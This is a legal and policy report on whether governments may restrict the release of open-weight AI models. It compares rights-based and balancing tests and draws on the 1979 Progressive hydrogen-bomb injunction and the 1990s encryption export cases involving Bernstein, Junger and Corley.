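# Restricting open-weight AI models and research: individual rights, government power and dual-use risk

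## What open weights are and the two ways of judging a restriction

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have released models this way. Governments now have to decide whether they may forbid, delay or license such releases. Similar disputes have arisen since the 1970s, as officials tried to hold back an article on the hydrogen bomb, encryption software, experiments on bird flu and computer files for printing guns. In these disputes, publishers claimed the freedom to share material that was both useful and dangerous, which governments said they had the power to restrict.

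### Weights and their release

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of calculation, and predicts the next fragment of text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions improve, so whatever the model can do depends on them. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan of the calculation) and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

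Most people never download a model's weights. They send questions to a company, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answers. The company can filter both questions and answers, keep records, close abusive accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. There are several degrees of access between this arrangement and a full download. Some companies let outside programmers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and some let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. A user who has downloaded the weights can run the model without going through the developer.

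Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. These licences do little to constrain users. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

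An open release also cannot be undone, whereas a company can open a closed model at any time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer with its own interest in open release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

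An open-weight model's main protections are part of the file that users download. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals, even by accident when a user fine-tunes a model on harmless material. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits deliberate tampering with them to well-resourced groups. But one such group can share an altered copy with people who have no technical skill.

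Leaving hazardous material out of the training data protects against harmful retraining better than adding defences later. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective, though it may weaken useful abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. Neither group considers the problem solved.

### What openness gives and what it risks

Researchers benefit most directly from open weights. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model's parameters, which an API does not supply. Outsiders can also audit an open model for bugs and biases and check whether it behaves as its developer says. Smaller firms can build on a model they could not have afforded to train, which adds competition to a market with few suppliers. A hospital or law office can run the model on its own machines and keep sensitive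 records there. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model to their language even if its developer had no commercial reason to do so, and a country that holds the weights depends less on a foreign company's goodwill.

The monetary value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software. The benefits now extend to models close to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

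The most serious risks are in biology and computer security. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. The provider of a closed model can look for such use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see such use or trace it to a person, so safeguards that depend on monitoring users stop working once the weights are released. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

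Open-weight models are dual-use, meaning that the same abilities can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. There is no clean way to release only the beneficial uses, so a ban takes the tool from defenders as well as attackers, while a release makes it available to both. Much of the debate is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Officials who assess releases one at a time can still underestimate the risk, because small increases may add up to a large one.

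### Who claims a freedom

When a government restricts a model, different people may object for different reasons. A developer may claim a right to publish its work, and a researcher may claim a right to examine the model and share the findings. A user may want the model as a tool for writing or programming, and a reader may want access to what it produces.

In the United States, these claims rest on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *AI + 1A*, a paper published by the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the developer's editorial control over training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Coleman (2026) made a similar argument in a slide presentation to Kentucky legislators, saying that the First Amendment protects builders, speakers and listeners.

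However, Barthold's conclusion is about what models produce, and a right to read a model's answers does not obviously include a right to download the model. Those who argue that it does compare weights to software, which some courts have treated as speech. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes both that comparison and a legal scholar's view that there is no general right to distribute weights.

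### Deciding by rights

A judge who applies a rights-based rule first asks whether the activity is protected. If it is, the government may interfere only on narrow, stated grounds. The first question therefore usually matters most, and for speech the answer is not always obvious. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes what courts have counted as speech. The Supreme Court has held that video games count because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's part in a virtual world. It has also said that creating and disseminating information is speech, and lower courts have concluded from this that computer code can qualify when it expresses or communicates ideas. Some speech, such as fraud and defamation, has historically not received full protection. Conduct does not become speech merely because someone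 intends it to express an idea.

Where the First Amendment applies, US courts are most hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order or licence requirement that stops publication in advance. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* quotes the Supreme Court's description of it as "the most serious and the least tolerable infringement" on free speech. The hostility goes back to the English licensing system, which required printers to get approval from church or state until 1695. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* traces the modern doctrine to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court struck down a law that let judges bar a newspaper from publishing scandalous or defamatory issues in the future. The majority held that the proper remedy for abuse was punishment after publication.

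The presumption against prior restraint is heavy but not absolute. In 1971 the Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But at least five of the nine justices accepted that some prior restraints could be constitutional. Justice Stewart would have allowed one where disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Open weights fit this standard badly because the damage is seldom direct or immediate and depends on what some unknown person later chooses to do. The damage may well be irreparable, however, since nobody can recall the file and punishing the publisher afterwards would leave every copy in circulation.

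A licensing scheme for models would also be difficult to classify. Courts accept permits that regulate the time, place or manner of speech, and FindLaw notes that states may license some businesses for health and safety reasons unrelated to speech. A regulator would present a model licence as a safety measure, but a developer would object that it requires government permission to publish.

Laws that do not block publication in advance may still face strict scrutiny, which courts apply to content-based laws. A law is content-based if it targets speech for its topic or message, or if officials cannot justify it without referring to what the speech communicates. Such a law is presumed unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. If weights count as speech, a ban on models that can explain how to culture a pathogen looks content-based,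 while a reporting requirement for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation looks much less so.

### Deciding by balancing

A judge who balances weighs the burden on a freedom against the public interest in restricting it. The American version is intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny and takes its classic form from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft registration certificate on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court was willing to assume that this had an element of speech, and upheld his conviction anyway. A regulation of conduct that incidentally limits speech survives, it held, on four conditions:

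- the regulation lies within the government's constitutional power;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- the incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

The law against destroying certificates met all four conditions, since it helped the government run the draft and applied whether or not anyone saw the certificate destroyed. Later decisions loosened the last condition. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government need not choose the least restrictive means, so long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

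Proportionality is the corresponding test in Europe. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, traces it from German administrative law to the European courts and then to Britain, where he is president of the Supreme Court. The European Convention on Human Rights states some rights in absolute terms, such as the prohibition of torture. Freedom of expression is a qualified right, which a state may limit where the law provides for it and a democratic society needs it. Sales and Rose (2025), in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, a case on British sanctions against Russia, restate the four stages of the test. With a ban on releasing a model's weights in mind, a court would go through them like this:

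1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Preventing a man-made epidemic surely is.
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective? A ban may fail here if equivalent models are a download away.
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure? Staged release, which widens access step by step as evidence accumulates, is the obvious rival.
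4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given how severe its consequences are?

The fourth stage has no counterpart in *O'Brien*. An American court applying intermediate scrutiny checks the government's purpose and how well the law fits it, but does not separately ask whether a well-fitted law burdens the speaker too heavily. The British sanctions case shows why this stage matters. The sanctions regime can freeze the assets of people whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing, and a developer forbidden to publish would be in a similar position, bearing a heavy loss to prevent harm by others. Courts applying proportionality can still side with the state. Reed notes that the European Court of Human Rights gives governments little discretion when they restrict political debate and much more when they invoke national security.

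Cost-benefit analysis drops the special place of rights altogether. An official compares the expected gains and losses of each option and picks the best total, with a burden on speech as one cost among others. In its simplest form, a restriction is worthwhile if

Δp × H > B + C

where H is the size of the harm, Δp is how much the restriction lowers its probability, B is the benefit the public loses and C is the cost of enforcement. What counts is the drop in probability, which may be close to zero if a foreign developer publishes a similar model the next week. Because release is irreversible, there is also some value in waiting: a developer who holds back this month can still publish next month. Tse and colleagues describe a release, of a model called GLM-5.3, that followed this logic. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access through an API came next, and the weights appeared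 only after the safety evaluations.

The 2024 US review uses nearly this method, but without the arithmetic. NTIA lists advantages and drawbacks for three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. For instance, restriction might make biological weapons harder to produce, but it would slow safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad. NTIA lists the constitutional objection among the drawbacks, next to the economic ones, whereas a judge would have started with it.

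### How American courts mix the two

American courts combine the two methods. The right at stake determines which test applies, and the court then weighs the competing interests under that test. In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it unlawful to distribute or maintain the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent gave up control. The company and a group of its users had sued. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim, keeping the personal data of 170 million American users from China, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. It then weighed the interests, giving substantial respect to the government's judgment on national security, and upheld the law.

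The choice of test shaped that result, because under strict scrutiny the Court would have presumed the law invalid. The government had also argued that China might covertly manipulate what users saw, and the challengers said this reason was about content. The Court avoided that question by finding that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone. A restriction on weights could easily be motivated by concern about both what a model can do and the content of its output.

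### Deadlock

Here, a deadlock is a dispute in which no binding ruling or stable rule settles either the right claimed or the power claimed. A dispute that a publisher or a government loses in court is therefore not a deadlock. The TikTok case was not one because the Court upheld the government's power to act against the app, though it left the threshold open. The 1979 injunction against the hydrogen bomb article is a much better candidate, because it was lifted after the same information appeared elsewhere and no appeals court ever reviewed it.

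This report uses nine disputes, beginning with that one, to examine three questions. Do conflicts between a publisher's rights and the state's power end in deadlock, or does a ruling, a new rule or a bargain usually settle them? When they are settled, how do deciding by rights and deciding by balancing differ in their results and in what each side has to prove? How well does each method work for dual-use material, where protecting the good uses means accepting some of the bad ones?

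## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around American nuclear weapons. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. With the Department of Energy's permission, he spent six months touring weapons plants and interviewing government employees, usually after explaining who he was. He had no security clearance and no access to classified weapons documents, although somebody may have inadvertently revealed a secret in conversation. By the end he had a description of how a hydrogen bomb works.

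Morland (2005) described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist for practical as well as moral reasons. He and his editors thought that people who understood the weapons would debate them more critically.

In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They answered that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite it. According to *The H Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily have reached what they called perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine refused the rewrite, and on 8 March the government sued. The local judge, a friend of the magazine, stepped aside, and the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren halted publication, saying he would think long and hard before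 giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

### Secret from its creation

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but information about nuclear weapons is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is classified as soon as it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified".

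Goodale (1979) explained how much this helped the government in *'Born Classified'*, a column written during the case. The government had to show only that the information in the article met the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It did not have to show that it had ever classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or taken it. The Act also let the government ask a judge for an injunction.

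Under this theory, a person holds restricted data as soon as they work out a correct design from library books. The government also argued that individually harmless public facts could become a secret when a writer combined them.

*The Progressive* made the government go to court, but publishers had given way to such claims before. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine changed the text and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

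### How Warren reached the injunction

Warren ruled on the basis of written statements and lawyers' arguments, and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts. He also turned down a proposal for an independent panel, which he thought would only add more opinions. The most important statements were secret. Morland and the editors could have read them by accepting security clearances, but the accompanying agreements would have stopped them from publishing. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had learned.

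The opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) starts from the heavy presumption against prior restraint, then turns to the exception that the Supreme Court described in *Near v. Minnesota*. The Court had remarked that nobody would question a government's power, in wartime, to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. The United States was not at war in 1979, but Warren reasoned that a nuclear war could begin without warning or preparation, so the exception had to cover technical information about the bomb as well.

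The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. A physicist at a government laboratory supported it, stating that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia entry. Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the public literature did not contain the design described in the manuscript. Warren sided with Bethe. He accepted that some of the information was public but gave weight to the skill of assembling it, which he compared to the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life*.

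Warren worried that the article could let a "medium size nation" avoid dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb faster. Only five countries had the weapon, some twenty-six years after the first American success, and he recalled that physicists in the 1930s had taken about a year to notice a mistake that later looked elementary. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. Nobody builds a hydrogen bomb "in the basement", he wrote, and a country would also need heavy industry and a corps of gifted scientists.

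Warren still had to distinguish the Pentagon Papers case, and he saw three differences. The Papers were historical, while the article was about a current weapon. In 1971 the government had shown no danger beyond embarrassment. And this time it could rely on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

The first and third differences are real, but Warren overstated the second. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), Justice White was confident that disclosure would do substantial damage to public interests, and Justice Stewart agreed with the government about some of the documents. Both still voted for the newspapers because they did not think serious damage was enough to justify a restraint. The third difference helped the government most, since White had stressed that no act of Congress authorised the restraint, but Warren concluded that he could have issued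 the injunction even without the statute.

### The two possible errors

Warren based his opinion mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe a right that Americans cherish, with what he believed was the first order of its kind in the country's history. People could correct that mistake later. If he wrongly let the magazine publish, he might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo and after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

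He also thought the first error would do little harm in practice, because the order covered only the technical passages and he could find no plausible reason why readers needed them to debate nuclear policy. Knoll disagreed, because he wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work. The best proof was that a freelance writer who knew hardly any physics had got past it, and without the technical passages readers would have had to take the magazine's word for that.

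Before issuing the order, Warren offered the parties mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had urged. Five mediators, two of them weapons scientists and two from the media, would try to agree on cuts to the article within ten days. The Federation thought that a courtroom was a bad place to settle such conflicts and expected more to arise, perhaps over genetic engineering. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the magazine's lawyer replied that the editors regarded their First Amendment rights as not negotiable. Warren issued the injunction on 26 March.

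Formally, the judge applied a rights-based rule and found that the case fell within a narrow exception, but the wording of his opinion suggests that he decided it mainly by weighing harms. Stewart's test in 1971 was whether disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Justice Brennan was stricter. He objected that the government's whole case rested on what "could", "might" or "may" happen, and he required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. But he accepted that the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

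In his findings, Warren mostly used "could", the word Brennan had rejected. He wrote that the article "could" provide enough information to speed up a weapons programme and "could" materially shorten the time that certain countries needed. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up those same countries' work. Two cabinet secretaries had firmly predicted more proliferation, but even a faster weapons programme takes years, and a government must then decide to use or threaten to use what it has built. Any such harm would be much less immediate than the loss of a troopship, which a submarine can sink the same night.

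The size of the possible harm closed the gap. This reasoning is legitimate in a cost-benefit calculation. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than silencing a magazine, and enforcement costs nothing, an injunction is justified once it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million. Stewart's test does not allow this, because it requires the government to show that the harm, however terrible, is also nearly certain and imminent. If a very large harm can make up for a small probability, the presumption against prior restraint gives the least protection to publications about the most dangerous subjects, and a government can nearly always describe some chain of events that ends in mass death.

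Few people at the time thought Warren had made a serious mistake. *The Washington Post*, which had won the Pentagon Papers case alongside *The New York Times*, told *The Progressive* not to publish. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Papers, believed that bomb designs should stay secret. Many news organisations expected the magazine to lose on appeal and feared that the precedent would hurt them all.

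### How the case ended

In the spring, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government conceded that a second report, which had also been on the public shelves, revealed all three of the concepts it was calling the essential secret. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

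In June, Warren (1979) refused to lift the injunction in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He held that an official mistake did not put the reports in the public domain. He dismissed newspaper and magazine articles published since March as speculative and fragmentary compared with Morland's. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports during the years when they were open to the public.

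The magazine appealed, and in July the U.S. Supreme Court denied a request to speed up the appeal (*Morland v. Sprecher*, 1979). The defendants had taken almost three months on their own brief and had long delayed raising the urgency of a prior restraint. The Court did not consider whether the injunction was lawful.

Meanwhile the lawsuit was spreading the secret. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. A student newspaper in Berkeley printed their letter in full despite a court order. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to another senator, without having seen Morland's article. The government obtained an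 order to stop the Berkeley paper from printing Hansen's letter, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published it.

The government then dropped its case as moot. The only record of the case at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit is *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), an entry of 1 October that dismisses the appeal without an opinion. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, after an injunction of about six months. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

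### What nobody decided

The case ended in deadlock. The magazine published its article without establishing a right to do so, and the government kept a statute whose reach no appeal court had tested. Committees of both houses of Congress held hearings on the born-secret rule but left it unchanged. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, argues that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for later classification decisions. The opinion can persuade other judges, but it does not bind them because it came from a single trial judge.

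The largest open question is whether the state can own, or at least control, an idea that a citizen works out alone. The argument for control is that a correct deduction helps a foreign weapons designer as much as a stolen document does. The argument against it is that secrecy laws usually bind people who accepted a duty of secrecy or took secret material, and Morland had done neither. Such a rule is also hard to obey, because someone who reasons from public facts cannot look up whether the result is secret, and asking an official, as *The Progressive* did, can lead to a lawsuit. The "reason to believe" requirement helps only a little, since officials can meet it by telephoning the author with a warning.

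The courts also left two narrower questions unresolved. The first was whether the Act's ban on communicating or disclosing restricted data covers publication in a magazine. Warren held that it does. In 1971 Justice Douglas had refused to read "communicates" that way in the Espionage Act, because Congress had used "publishes" elsewhere in the same chapter. No higher court decided whether his argument also applied to nuclear data. The second question was whether the First Amendment protects technical data at all. The government argued on appeal that it does not. If it had won on that point, it would not have had to overcome the presumption against prior restraint. The answer would matter to any proposal to classify AI research.

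### Was the injunction justified?

Warren's order was defensible given what he knew in March. One of the most eminent physicists alive had sworn that the design was not public. A preliminary order could be lifted, whereas publication was irreversible. Warren had also tried to avoid issuing an order. A judge openly balancing harms could reasonably have delayed publication briefly while experts tested the claims.

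But Warren had declined to have the claims tested, and some of his own findings counted against the order. If a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a corps of scientists, the shortage of those may explain why only five countries had one, and secrecy may have added little. Morland's success also counted against the order, because if he could find the design in six months, a foreign government with trained physicists could presumably do it faster. The order is hard to defend on Stewart's test at any point, and it looks weaker still after June, when Warren kept the injunction even though he knew that a report containing the whole secret had been on open shelves.

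The absence of a catastrophe after the article appeared is weak evidence that the judge was wrong, though critics sometimes rely on it. If publication had carried a one in twenty chance of nuclear war, that would have been an excellent reason to stop a magazine article. Yet nineteen times out of twenty no war would have followed, and the article would have seemed harmless.

The harm that Warren feared would also be hard to detect. A country that saved two years of research would not announce it. Experts dispute whether any new country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and if one has, outsiders could hardly work out how much *The Progressive*, Hansen's letter, material on library shelves and the country's own physicists had each contributed. The effect of publishing the article in March is also unknown, because it came out half a year late and after other disclosures.

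The quiet aftermath does count against one of Warren's findings, that the damage would be direct and immediate, because such damage should have been visible. The events of that September support a different criticism, that the injunction was of limited use. An order against one magazine could protect the secret only until someone else worked it out and published it, and a hobbyist did so within six months.

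## Encryption software and export licences in the 1990s

To stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article in 1979, the government had to learn of it in time and persuade a judge that it was dangerous. Encryption software was easier to restrict because the law on arms exports already required a licence to send it abroad, and officials treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Anyone who wanted to publish without permission had to take the government to court, as the mathematician Daniel Bernstein did in 1995.

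### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a readable message using a mathematical procedure and a key, which works like a password. Governments long dominated the field, guarding their own secrets and trying to read those of others. By the 1990s encryption also protected cash-machine transactions and private email, and mathematicians studied it at universities. But the State Department still kept all cryptographic systems and software on its Munitions List, the register of military goods that nobody could export without a licence, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) explained in Bernstein's case.

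The US government feared that foreign armies and criminal groups would use strong American encryption to hide their messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. How well a cipher resists attack depends partly on the length of its key. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an agency with enough computing power can try them all. Each additional bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁷² times as long, which is infeasible.

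The exceptions to the export rules allowed encryption to be sent abroad if the government had some prospect of decrypting it. From the end of 1996, companies could export products with 56-bit keys after a single review if they promised to develop "recoverable" products, which let someone other than the user obtain the key. Recoverable products also qualified for an exception.

### Snuffle and the licence rules

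As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and implemented it as two programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether its rules covered them, and in August officials told him that Snuffle was a defence article. The news outlet SAN (2026) reports that he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing the program online, or risk civil and criminal penalties.

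Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the State Department refused permission for the academic paper as well as the code. A list of documents that Bernstein compiled in *Bernstein v. United States* includes a 1984 memo in which the Justice Department had already told the State Department about First Amendment violations.

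In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use exports. The new rules kept largely the same licensing policy, as the government acknowledged in a 2002 court filing, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials assessed whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, and had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President. A rejected applicant apparently could not ask a court to review the decision.

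In some ways publishers were worse off. The Commerce rules generally did not cover information that was already public, an exclusion that now matters to AI developers, but Clinton's order denied it to encryption software. Encryption software also lost the exceptions for fundamental research and teaching. Encryption code could be exported anywhere without a licence in a printed book, but not on a disk.

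### The district court's broad ruling

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first judge to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She also reasoned that object code is a language, because it still contains the text of the source program.

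In December 1996 Patel held that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. By then Clinton had moved encryption to Commerce, so Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 she ruled against the new rules as well. She judged them by three safeguards that the Supreme Court had laid down in a case on film censorship:

- officials may hold up publication only for a short, fixed time before a court reviews the matter;
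- that review must be available quickly;
- the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified.

Publishers of encryption software had to apply for an export licence and had no guarantee that a judge would ever review the decision.

This approach let Patel treat the dispute as purely legal. She did not have to estimate how much intelligence the country would lose if Snuffle went online, whereas the potential harm from publication had dominated Judge Warren's opinion on the hydrogen bomb article. The government would have lost even with an excellent reason for controlling encryption, because the licensing system lacked proper procedures. It might have saved the system by adding deadlines and judicial review.

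Patel did not think that calling code speech settled the matter. She criticised Bernstein for assuming that the consequences of speech were irrelevant, and the government for assuming that it could separate what code does from what it communicates. The government's exemption for books undermined its position, because its lawyers conceded that someone could turn printed code into working software. Having to retype or scan a book would delay a hobbyist but have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

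Her injunction had little practical effect. Within days, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) announced in *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* that she had suspended it and would limit it to Bernstein and his program during an appeal. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that represented Bernstein, the appeals court then suspended the narrower injunction too, without giving reasons.

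### A narrower ruling, and its withdrawal

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld Patel's decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules let officials "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. But she limited the ruling to source code and declined to rule on object code. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as economists use graphs. Although source code may be easy to compile, people also write it for others to analyse.

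The distinction is sensible as a test of what counts as speech, but it does little to help a government contain a dual-use tool. Anyone who downloads source code to study it can also compile and run it, so a right to publish source code is in practice a right to distribute the working program.

The majority was also shaky. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but, as Internet Library reports, saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often expresses nothing, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. The case never reached the Supreme Court, because in September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). People still quote the opinion, but it has no legal force.

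### How Bernstein's case ended

In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules. People could post encryption source code publicly without waiting for a licence, provided they notified the department and the NSA at the same time. Companies could export most commercial encryption products, whatever the key length, after a technical review.

Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and allowed him to post his paper and code, but the court record shows no settlement. The closest the two sides came to an agreement was in March 2000, when both recommended sending the case back to Patel. The appeals court did so in April.

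Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002. He objected that cryptographers still had to send their software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners (press release relayed in McCullagh, 2002, *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*). If the source code was not public, they also had to wait for approval. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised not to enforce these rules against researchers working together at conferences. Patel then dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Her order allowed Bernstein to return if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" (quoted in Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

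The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates this ruling to 8 July 2003, but news reports dated the dismissal to October, when Bernstein issued his press release. The Clearinghouse gives the reason as lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein had not shown the kind of injury a court can remedy. His website, cr.yp.to, gives it as ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough. The government formally won, and Bernstein got no court order.

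Bernstein did get promises covering the work that he and other researchers wanted to do. Exporters who had broken the old rules could still face penalties. The *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* (2002) cites a $95,000 fine that the government had announced that February for unlicensed encryption exports in 1998 and 1999.

### Junger and Corley

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, observed that the dismissal left a case from Ohio as the leading precedent. In that case, Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

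The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought the function of source code overshadowed its expressive side. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit unanimously disagreed. They held that the First Amendment protects source code as an "expressive means" by which programmers share what they know about programming. They said courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. For that step, they pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them.

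The judges in *Junger* accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence before them did not settle whether it did in this case. They returned the case to the trial court because the export rules had changed in the meantime. They therefore established that source code has some protection as speech but did not decide whether the export controls had violated it.

The following year a different court applied the whole test. DVDs carried encryption that stopped people from copying films, and in 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two collaborators wrote a program, DeCSS, that removed it. Eric Corley, who ran a magazine and website for hackers, posted the program with an article about it because, he said, his readers expected to see the evidence. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that banned trafficking in such tools, and after a trial the judge ordered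 him to take DeCSS down and stop linking to it.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that computer programs can be speech, and went further than Fletcher by including object code. The judges noted that experienced programmers can read object code, and that a text does not lose protection because few people understand it. The court based protection on the audience, so a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, but code can also convey ideas to another programmer, and that part has a claim to protection.

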